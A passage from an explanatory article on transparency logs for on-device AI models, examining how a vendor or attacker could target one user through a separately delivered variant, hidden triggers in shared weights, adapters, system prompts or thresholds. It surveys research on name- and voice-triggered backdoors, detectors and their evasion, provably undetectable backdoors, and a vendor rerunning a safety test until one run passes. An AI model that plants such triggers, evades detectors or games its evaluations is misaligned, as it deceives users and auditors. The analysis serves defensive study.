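- If 1% of phones report, the average variant produces 25 reports. The chance that any legitimate variant produces none is negligible, so M′ stands out.

One percent would be far too few to find the woman's phone, but enough to show that hardly anyone has the package listed in the log. Real variants are less evenly distributed than this, and one for a rare language on an old phone might also produce no reports, so the vendor would have to explain each such case. The phones also need a way to prove they are real, or the vendor could send false reports in support of M′.

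### Test builds

A legitimate package can also have very few recipients. Software companies often make test builds for their own staff or a few outside testers. In a fictional case study from Transparency.dev, some publishers offer debugging versions to limited audiences. These publishers don't mind if a public log lists the versions, as long as the log doesn't contain the files.

This gives a sender a plausible excuse. Fina said that its 12 certificates were for internal testing and that it had destroyed the private keys. The certificates named a made-up company called "TEST D.D.", which fits that account, but Cloudflare had no way to verify that the keys were gone. A vendor could also say that M′ was for internal testing and had been destroyed, and an outsider would have no way to verify that it was gone.

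Test builds can also be released by accident. Google lists internal development builds, along with stolen keys and insider attacks, among the reasons a validly signed file may not be one its maker meant to release. A vendor could handle both problems by signing test models with a separate key that a phone accepts only after its owner has joined the test program. The sender could then no longer pass M′ off as a test, because the woman never joined.

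### What each sender has to get past

The table assumes that phones refuse unlogged packages and require countersignatures from witnesses. Witnesses are independent parties that prevent a log's operator from showing different people different versions of the log.

| Sender | Hash | Signature | Log | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with the signing key | No help if the thief also supplies the hash | Valid | Requires an entry, which the vendor could recognize as false | Prevent a separate log for the victim |
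| Insider who can sign | No help | Valid | Requires an entry, which colleagues could recognize as false | Prevent a separate log for the victim |
| Intruder on a hub or download server | Helps if the expected hash comes from elsewhere | Stops new files but not old signed ones | Stops unlogged files but not old logged ones | Expose an out-of-date view of the log |
| Vendor | No help | Valid | Requires an entry, but the vendor chooses its description | Prevent a separate log for the victim |
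| Vendor under a secret order | No help | Valid | Requires an entry, which staff may not explain | Prevent a separate log unless the order also covers enough witnesses |

How much a log helps against someone who steals the signing key depends on who can write to the log. Google adds entries to its app log in a separate process from signing, so a thief can't log a package with the key alone. Sigstore's public log accepts entries from anyone with a valid signature, so a thief can log the package himself, and the vendor has to find the entry.

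An insider may be able to use the normal release process, which would log the file automatically. Billy Lau, a security engineer at Google, told Help Net Security that no single person at the company has the access needed to publish a file without triggering checks. This is Google's description of its own controls, and it doesn't rule out several employees working together. Auditors of Meta's AI service found that one employee had compiled a critical program by hand, so such controls can have gaps.

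Signatures are the main protection against an intruder on a hub, a route that intelligence agencies have considered. According to CyberScoop, documents released by Edward Snowden show that by 2011 the US National Security Agency was studying how to compromise Google's app store and replace genuine apps with altered ones that could spy on users or show them targeted propaganda. The documents describe a plan and aren't evidence that the agency carried it out.

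If the vendor itself delivers a targeted model, the log guarantees only that there is an entry to find. A secret order makes that entry harder to interpret, because employees who would normally answer a researcher's question about it may break the law by doing so.

### Court orders to change software

Courts and governments have ordered companies to weaken their products, although none of the documented cases involves an AI model. In the best-known case, a US judge ordered Apple on February 16, 2016, to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

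The order, published by the Department of Justice, suggested that Apple supply signed software without this protection. Apple would code the software with the phone's unique identifier so that it "would only load and execute" on that phone. This would have protected other iPhone owners, but the government was still demanding software made for exactly one device. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case in March 2016 after getting into the phone without Apple's help. The courts therefore never settled whether the government could compel a company to make such software.

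In CIO Africa's *Apple ordered to assist in unlocking iPhone used by San Bernardino attacker*, Kevin Bankston, then director of the Open Technology Institute, a policy group, warned that the same power could force companies to secretly install malware through automatic updates. The FBI had made its demand in public and already had the phone, but someone who receives a compelled update over the internet would know nothing about it.

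British law provides for secrecy around technical capability notices, which the government can issue under the Investigatory Powers Act. These notices require a company to be able to give the authorities access to customers' data. The government used one to demand access to encrypted data that Apple's customers stored online. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users instead of building a way around it. The government then asked for Apple's legal challenge to be heard entirely in secret, but the court refused, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*.

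Britain withdrew that notice after pressure from the United States and later issued another that covered only British users, according to Singh in *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*. Apple challenged this one too. On November 19, 2026, three Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had to acknowledge that a notice existed. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. The notice's contents were still secret, and the tribunal didn't expect to hear the main case until 2027, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

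The British notices show that a large company can be under an order for months without being able to confirm it. If one of those notices had required an extra log entry, a monitor who asked Apple about the entry would have received no useful answer. The notices concern stored data, however, so they don't show that any government has ordered targeted delivery.

### Does full transparency make covert updates infeasible?

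Dave Kleidermacher of Google, who writes as davek, says Android's logs address the threats of secret legal orders, insiders and attacks on suppliers, and concludes that "full binary transparency makes covert distribution infeasible." The claim is strongest against thieves and intruders, who would have great difficulty delivering anything unnoticed if every phone refused unlogged software and the vendor reliably checked its log.

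A public log offers weaker protection against a vendor that follows an order to log the file. In *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (bford, 2016), the researcher Bryan Ford imagined a government forcing Apple to sign an altered version of iOS 11.2.1 for phones that required countersignatures from many independent witnesses. The witnesses couldn't recognize the hidden change, but they would see two different systems with the same version number. If Apple called the second one "11.2.1fbi" or "11.2.1.1", they would see a signed system that hardly anyone had received. Ford expected security companies to notice and compare the two files.

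His argument works well for an operating system with a few public images per version, but less well for a closed model with 400 variants, because researchers can't get the model's files and don't know how many phones received each variant. The altered model would have a permanent public record, but its recipient and purpose could remain secret.

Google defines each entry in its app log as a claim that the file is an official app "meant for public consumption". If Google were ordered to log an app made for one person, the entry would therefore be a false public statement, which might give the company another legal argument for refusing.

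A government could also order someone to suppress an alert. Treitz shows that a monitor can "sleep on" a false certificate, finding it but telling no one. To outsiders, this looks the same as if the monitor had never received the certificate. The paper proposes that monitors sign receipts for the versions of the log they have seen and give them to users, so that a monitor can't later deny having seen an entry, but it only sketches the idea. A simpler precaution is to have several monitors in different countries, since one government would find it hard to silence all of them.

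The third possibility is an order to disable the check. Ford points out that if a phone installs an update before reporting it, the update can turn off the reporting. An attacker who controls the phone's internet connection can also block the report. Ford proposes that the phone require proof of publication before it accepts an update. An update that removes the check would then need its own log entry. Researchers could find the change if the vendor sent the update to everyone, while an update made for one phone would appear in the log as another unexplained entry.

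Current Android phones don't appear to enforce such a check, so an order to disable it may not be necessary. A vendor could probably deliver a targeted model to one of these phones as a separate download without adding an entry to any public log, and the owner would have no practical way to find out.

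## How can one logged model still treat people differently?

Two phones with byte-identical model packages can still give their owners different answers, because a model's answers depend on its input and settings as well as its weights. Suppose every phone in the earlier example refuses unlogged models. The woman the sender has singled out then runs M, the same package as everyone else, but the sender still has several ways to treat her differently.

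| Route | Would a hash of the whole package reveal it? | What else the vendor would have to log |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden trigger in the shared weights | No, because every phone has the trigger | Nothing that would reveal it, so somebody has to examine the model |
| A system prompt, threshold or feature flag sent separately | Only if the package includes it | Every permitted text and value, and the rule for choosing between them |
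| An adapter loaded over the shared model | Yes, if the phone hashes the adapter too | Each adapter, with its base model and task |
| Personal data or search results in the input | No | The code and templates that build the input, and any shared collection of documents |
| Training on the phone | No, because every trained copy has its own hash | The starting weights, training code and training settings |

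### Triggers that respond to a person

A trigger is anything in the input that switches on a backdoor. An assistant that drafts replies may have its owner's name in its input, so a vendor could try to train a model that behaves differently for one name. Every phone would still hold the same weights, so the log would show nothing unusual.

A person's voice can trigger a backdoor in a model. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech-recognition models to write a fixed false phrase when one chosen person spoke. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench, and they needed only two minutes of her real speech, plus speech from a cloned voice. In Whisper-medium, an open model from OpenAI, the phrase appeared for 90.2% of new recordings of her and 1.7% of clips of other speakers. In NVIDIA's Parakeet, the figures were 97.0% and 0%.

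The alteration raised Whisper-medium's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2% on one set of recordings that the researchers had kept out of training. A tester could notice the increase, but only by comparing the model with an unaltered version. Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor, though a phone's owner usually can't retrain the vendor's model.

Language models can respond to names in a similar way. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, some of which wrote negatively about Elon Musk when a prompt concerned him. The strongest example for each of six base models did this in 55% to 100% of answers to prompts about him and at most 3% of other answers. These models disparage the person being discussed, regardless of who is asking. A trigger based on the user's name seems feasible, but the study didn't test one.

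Triggers can also fire for people other than their target. A model that Hughes and colleagues trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of tests. A trigger meant for one woman might therefore fire for people with similar names, which would make it easier to discover.

A trigger in the shared weights leaves evidence on every phone, unlike a special package sent to one phone. The vendor also can't deny releasing those weights, because they are in the log, but somebody still has to find the trigger.

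### What detectors can find

Earlier backdoor detectors worked best on classifiers with few possible outputs and struggled with language models. In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers found that standard safety training didn't remove backdoors from language models.

A Microsoft team has since built a scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works as follows:

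1. It has the model generate text under 510 different sampling settings, in the hope that some memorized examples will appear.
2. It collects phrases that recur in this text.
3. It adds each phrase to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger, such as answers that become unusually uniform.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and focuses on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simpler version of the first step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

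Hughes and colleagues tested a more direct search. They inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens (the word pieces a model reads) into about 150 prompts, for roughly 3.6 million trials per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and an auditor who doesn't suspect a particular name might leave it out. Three methods that construct a suspicious input instead of choosing from a list never found the trigger.

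Khilar looks for triggers without running the model, by comparing its weights with those of a trusted original and several clean variants. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with well under a billion weights each. When the attacker trained models to keep Khilar's measurement low, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

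Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered such triggers in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. Searching the model's internals for the backdoor's effect can also mislead. The developers of Gaperon-8B planted a harmless Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the model's internal signals still looked English through most of its later layers.

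An auditor with the model's files therefore has a good chance of finding a fixed phrase if the attacker took no special precautions, but a much lower chance of finding one person's name or voice. The woman could change the name on her phone and see whether the assistant behaves differently, but she would first need a reason to suspect it.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better detectors may not solve the problem, because some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a small detail, such as the last digits of the amount.

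Their definition compares an honestly trained model, h, with a backdoored one, h′. For every efficient detector D, it requires:

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| ≤ ε

Pr means probability, 1 means the detector raises an alarm, and ε is negligibly small, so the detector raises alarms about equally often for both models. "Efficient" excludes searches whose running time grows too fast to be practical.

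One theorem shows that a backdoor can be hidden from detectors that can submit inputs and see the answers but can't read the weights. It applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Digital signatures rest on the same assumption. In the proof, the backdoor's trigger is a valid signature hidden in the input, so finding even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ would require forging a signature. An auditor who can read the weights might still spot the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

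The theorem for detectors that have the weights and the training data is much narrower. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure and uses the agreed data, but chooses those random numbers in a special way. Detecting this would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding certain sparse patterns in noisy data, is hard.

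This doesn't show that the vendor of a language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has the model's weights. The proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weights of pre-trained models don't have one.

Later work has moved closer to real models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish certain deep networks from backdoored ones. The proof still requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix and the other layers not to stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The paper also notes that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could fool the model even more effectively than the keyholder. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in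 Latent Space* (2026) extends this research to modern image classifiers. It also describes an earlier design for language models with a backdoor that nobody can feasibly trigger without the secret, but that isn't fully hidden from someone with the weights.

These proofs fit the woman's case poorly. They concern inputs that only the keyholder can prepare, so the sender would have to get a specially altered message or image onto her phone. Her name would work as a trigger without any such alteration, but anyone who tested the model with her name could find the trigger.

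*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor is easier to reconstruct if the attacker can plant it only through the labels on training examples. Training a model to recognize a trigger is a way to learn the rule behind that trigger, so an auditor with as many labeled examples as the attacker used could repeat it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

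This is reassuring about outsiders who poison training data, but a vendor can edit the weights directly. The auditor also needs examples that set off the trigger, which may be the hardest thing to get. Finally, Kaneko assumes the auditor can see every system prompt and setting the model uses, and a log of model hashes doesn't provide those.

### Prompts, thresholds and adapters

A system prompt is text that an app adds before the user's words, such as an instruction to keep summaries short. A feature flag is a setting that switches a function on or off for chosen users. A server that sends these separately from the model package can vary them without changing the package.

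Suppose M gives a fraudulent message a score of 0.91, and phones warn their owners about anything above 0.85. The sender raises the threshold on the woman's phone to 0.95. Her model computes the same score as everyone else's, but she sees no warning. Similarly, an extra line in the system prompt could make the assistant leave a subject out of her summaries.

Logging every permitted prompt and value would expose this different treatment, if the phone refuses all others. Meta already logs hashes of the prompts in its private AI service. The log must also include the rule for choosing between permitted values. A phone can apply "use 0.70 in child mode" by itself, but "use whichever value the server sends" would still let the server choose a different permitted value for each person.

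Adapters suit targeted delivery because they are small, and Chrome already downloads them separately from the base model. The phone therefore has to hash each adapter as well as the base model. Each log entry should also state the adapter's task, so that the vendor can't load that adapter for a different task.

A log entry doesn't show whether an adapter is harmful. Khilar cites detectors that try to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones by their weights. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, a poisoned adapter always looked more suspicious than a clean one. At 7 billion weights, this was true only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

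### Personal data, search results and training

An assistant is supposed to use its owner's contacts, calendar and messages, so two people who ask the same question should often get different answers. Logging this data publicly would expose it, but the vendor can instead log the code that selects the data and the template that the phone fills in.

Search results come from a server, which could send the woman a slanted selection for an unbiased model to summarize. For a fixed collection, such as a medical handbook, the vendor could publish the root hash of a Merkle tree of its pages and send an inclusion proof with each result. Her phone could reject a page written only for her, but it couldn't detect whether the server had left out a better one. This method would be impractical for a live web search because the pages change constantly.

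Another model may also write part of the input. Krčo and colleagues used an altered speech model to add an instruction to transfer $5,000, and the instruction appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts. In a simulated bank, assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic carried it out in up to 87.5% of cases. The assistants' own models were unaltered, so their hashes would have matched everyone else's. The log therefore has to cover every model that contributes to the answer.

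When a phone trains its own copy of a logged model, the copy may behave differently from the original. Krčo and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training) itself triggers a change in behavior. Such a model could pass every test and change only after a phone had trained it. Auditors would have to train copies in the same way and test those too.

### Did anyone test the model with this hash?

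A safety report about "assistant model 4.1" may not describe any model that people run. The vendor might have tested the full-precision weights with one system prompt, while phones run 400 smaller variants with a different prompt. A useful test record would include the hash of the tested package along with the prompt, settings, test questions and results.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose records that cover the model's whole history:

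1. At each stage, from preparing the data to training, testing and deployment, software hashes every file that goes in or comes out.
2. The work runs in a protected area of the processor, and a key from that area signs a record of the hashes and the program that ran.
3. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the finished model back to its data.
4. A transparency log stores the records, and a verifier follows the links as far back as necessary.

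The data and weights can stay private, because outsiders can check the links using hashes. In preliminary tests, the system added less than 8% overhead to training. Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned only small language models, so the result is weak evidence about training a large one on thousands of graphics processors. They acknowledge that hardware support for attesting such processors is still a problem.

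### When the record's author is dishonest

A signed test result proves that the vendor made a claim about a particular package. The claim may be false, but the vendor can't later say it was about a different model.

With *Atlas*, the vendor can't simply invent a result, because the record also identifies the program that ran and its inputs. This guarantee depends on the hardware and on the people who run the log and check the records, whom *Atlas* assumes to be trustworthy. The hardware could be a weak point, since auditors of Meta's service found stolen processor keys freely available online.

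Even a genuine test record can be misleading. Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test by luck in 10% of runs, and the vendor runs the test 20 times and publishes only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If the vendor had to log every run before starting it, outsiders could see that 19 results were missing. Logging wouldn't help if the model had a backdoor that the test questions never triggered, because the record would then accurately show a good result for a backdoored model.

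Training records have a similar limit. Proof that a company ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data would not rule out the 2022 backdoor, which is planted through the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the client supply those numbers, having the company prove it sampled them correctly, or having several servers generate them together. A hash of the training data also doesn't show that the data is free of poisoned examples.

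A more ambitious scheme would let outsiders repeat the tests behind a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The developer would put the package's hash in the model's public name, record the complete test run in protected hardware, and give a copy of the model to a third party. The third party would publish the copy once conditions agreed in advance were met, such as open models becoming equally capable. Researchers could then confirm that the copy matched the logged hash and run the tests again.

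Reproducing the answers exactly would require the original random choices and a processor that rounds the same way. The check might come years after the model had disappeared from people's phones, but a developer that expected the check would still have a reason not to falsify its results.

### What fuller logging would expose

Logging every phone's configuration could reveal a lot about individuals. If the assistant has 20 on-off settings, they allow 2^20 combinations, or about 1.05 million, roughly one for each phone in the example. A public list of each phone's combination could identify people and might show who uses accessibility features. The vendor should instead log the permitted values of each setting separately, 40 in all, without recording who has which value.

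Publishing the values also has costs. New prompts could disclose unfinished features, and a scam filter's threshold would help scammers adjust their messages. A commitment hides a value while preventing the vendor from changing it later. The vendor picks a long random number, r, and logs:

H(r || setting)

Without r, anyone could find the threshold by hashing all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and looking for a match, but r makes guessing infeasible. The vendor sends r and the threshold to the phones, which recompute the hash and refuse a threshold that doesn't match. If the log allows only one commitment for each setting and version, outsiders can see that everyone has the same value without knowing what it is.

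A scammer might extract r from his own phone, so the threshold might not stay secret from everyone. Commitments work better for information that never reaches phones, such as training data. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a trainer publish one value for an entire dataset and later prove whether a particular item was in it. This could help settle a copyright dispute without revealing the rest of the data. But a dishonest trainer could also have used data outside the committed set.

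A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could show that the finished weights came from the committed dataset. Meiklejohn and colleagues reported that, as of 2025, no such system had been shown to work for large models with reasonable resources. A commitment can't show that a hidden prompt or setting is harmless, so an auditor would still have to see the prompt or setting itself.

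Experiments can stay private without letting the vendor choose who takes part. The vendor could log that 10% of phones will use prompt B, and each phone could privately draw a random number to decide whether it is one of them. The public would learn the size of the experiment but not who was in it, and the vendor couldn't deliberately include a particular person. Apple's delivery system for A/B tests could in principle work this way. But the phone's software would make the draw, so outsiders would need to inspect that software to know the draw was fair.
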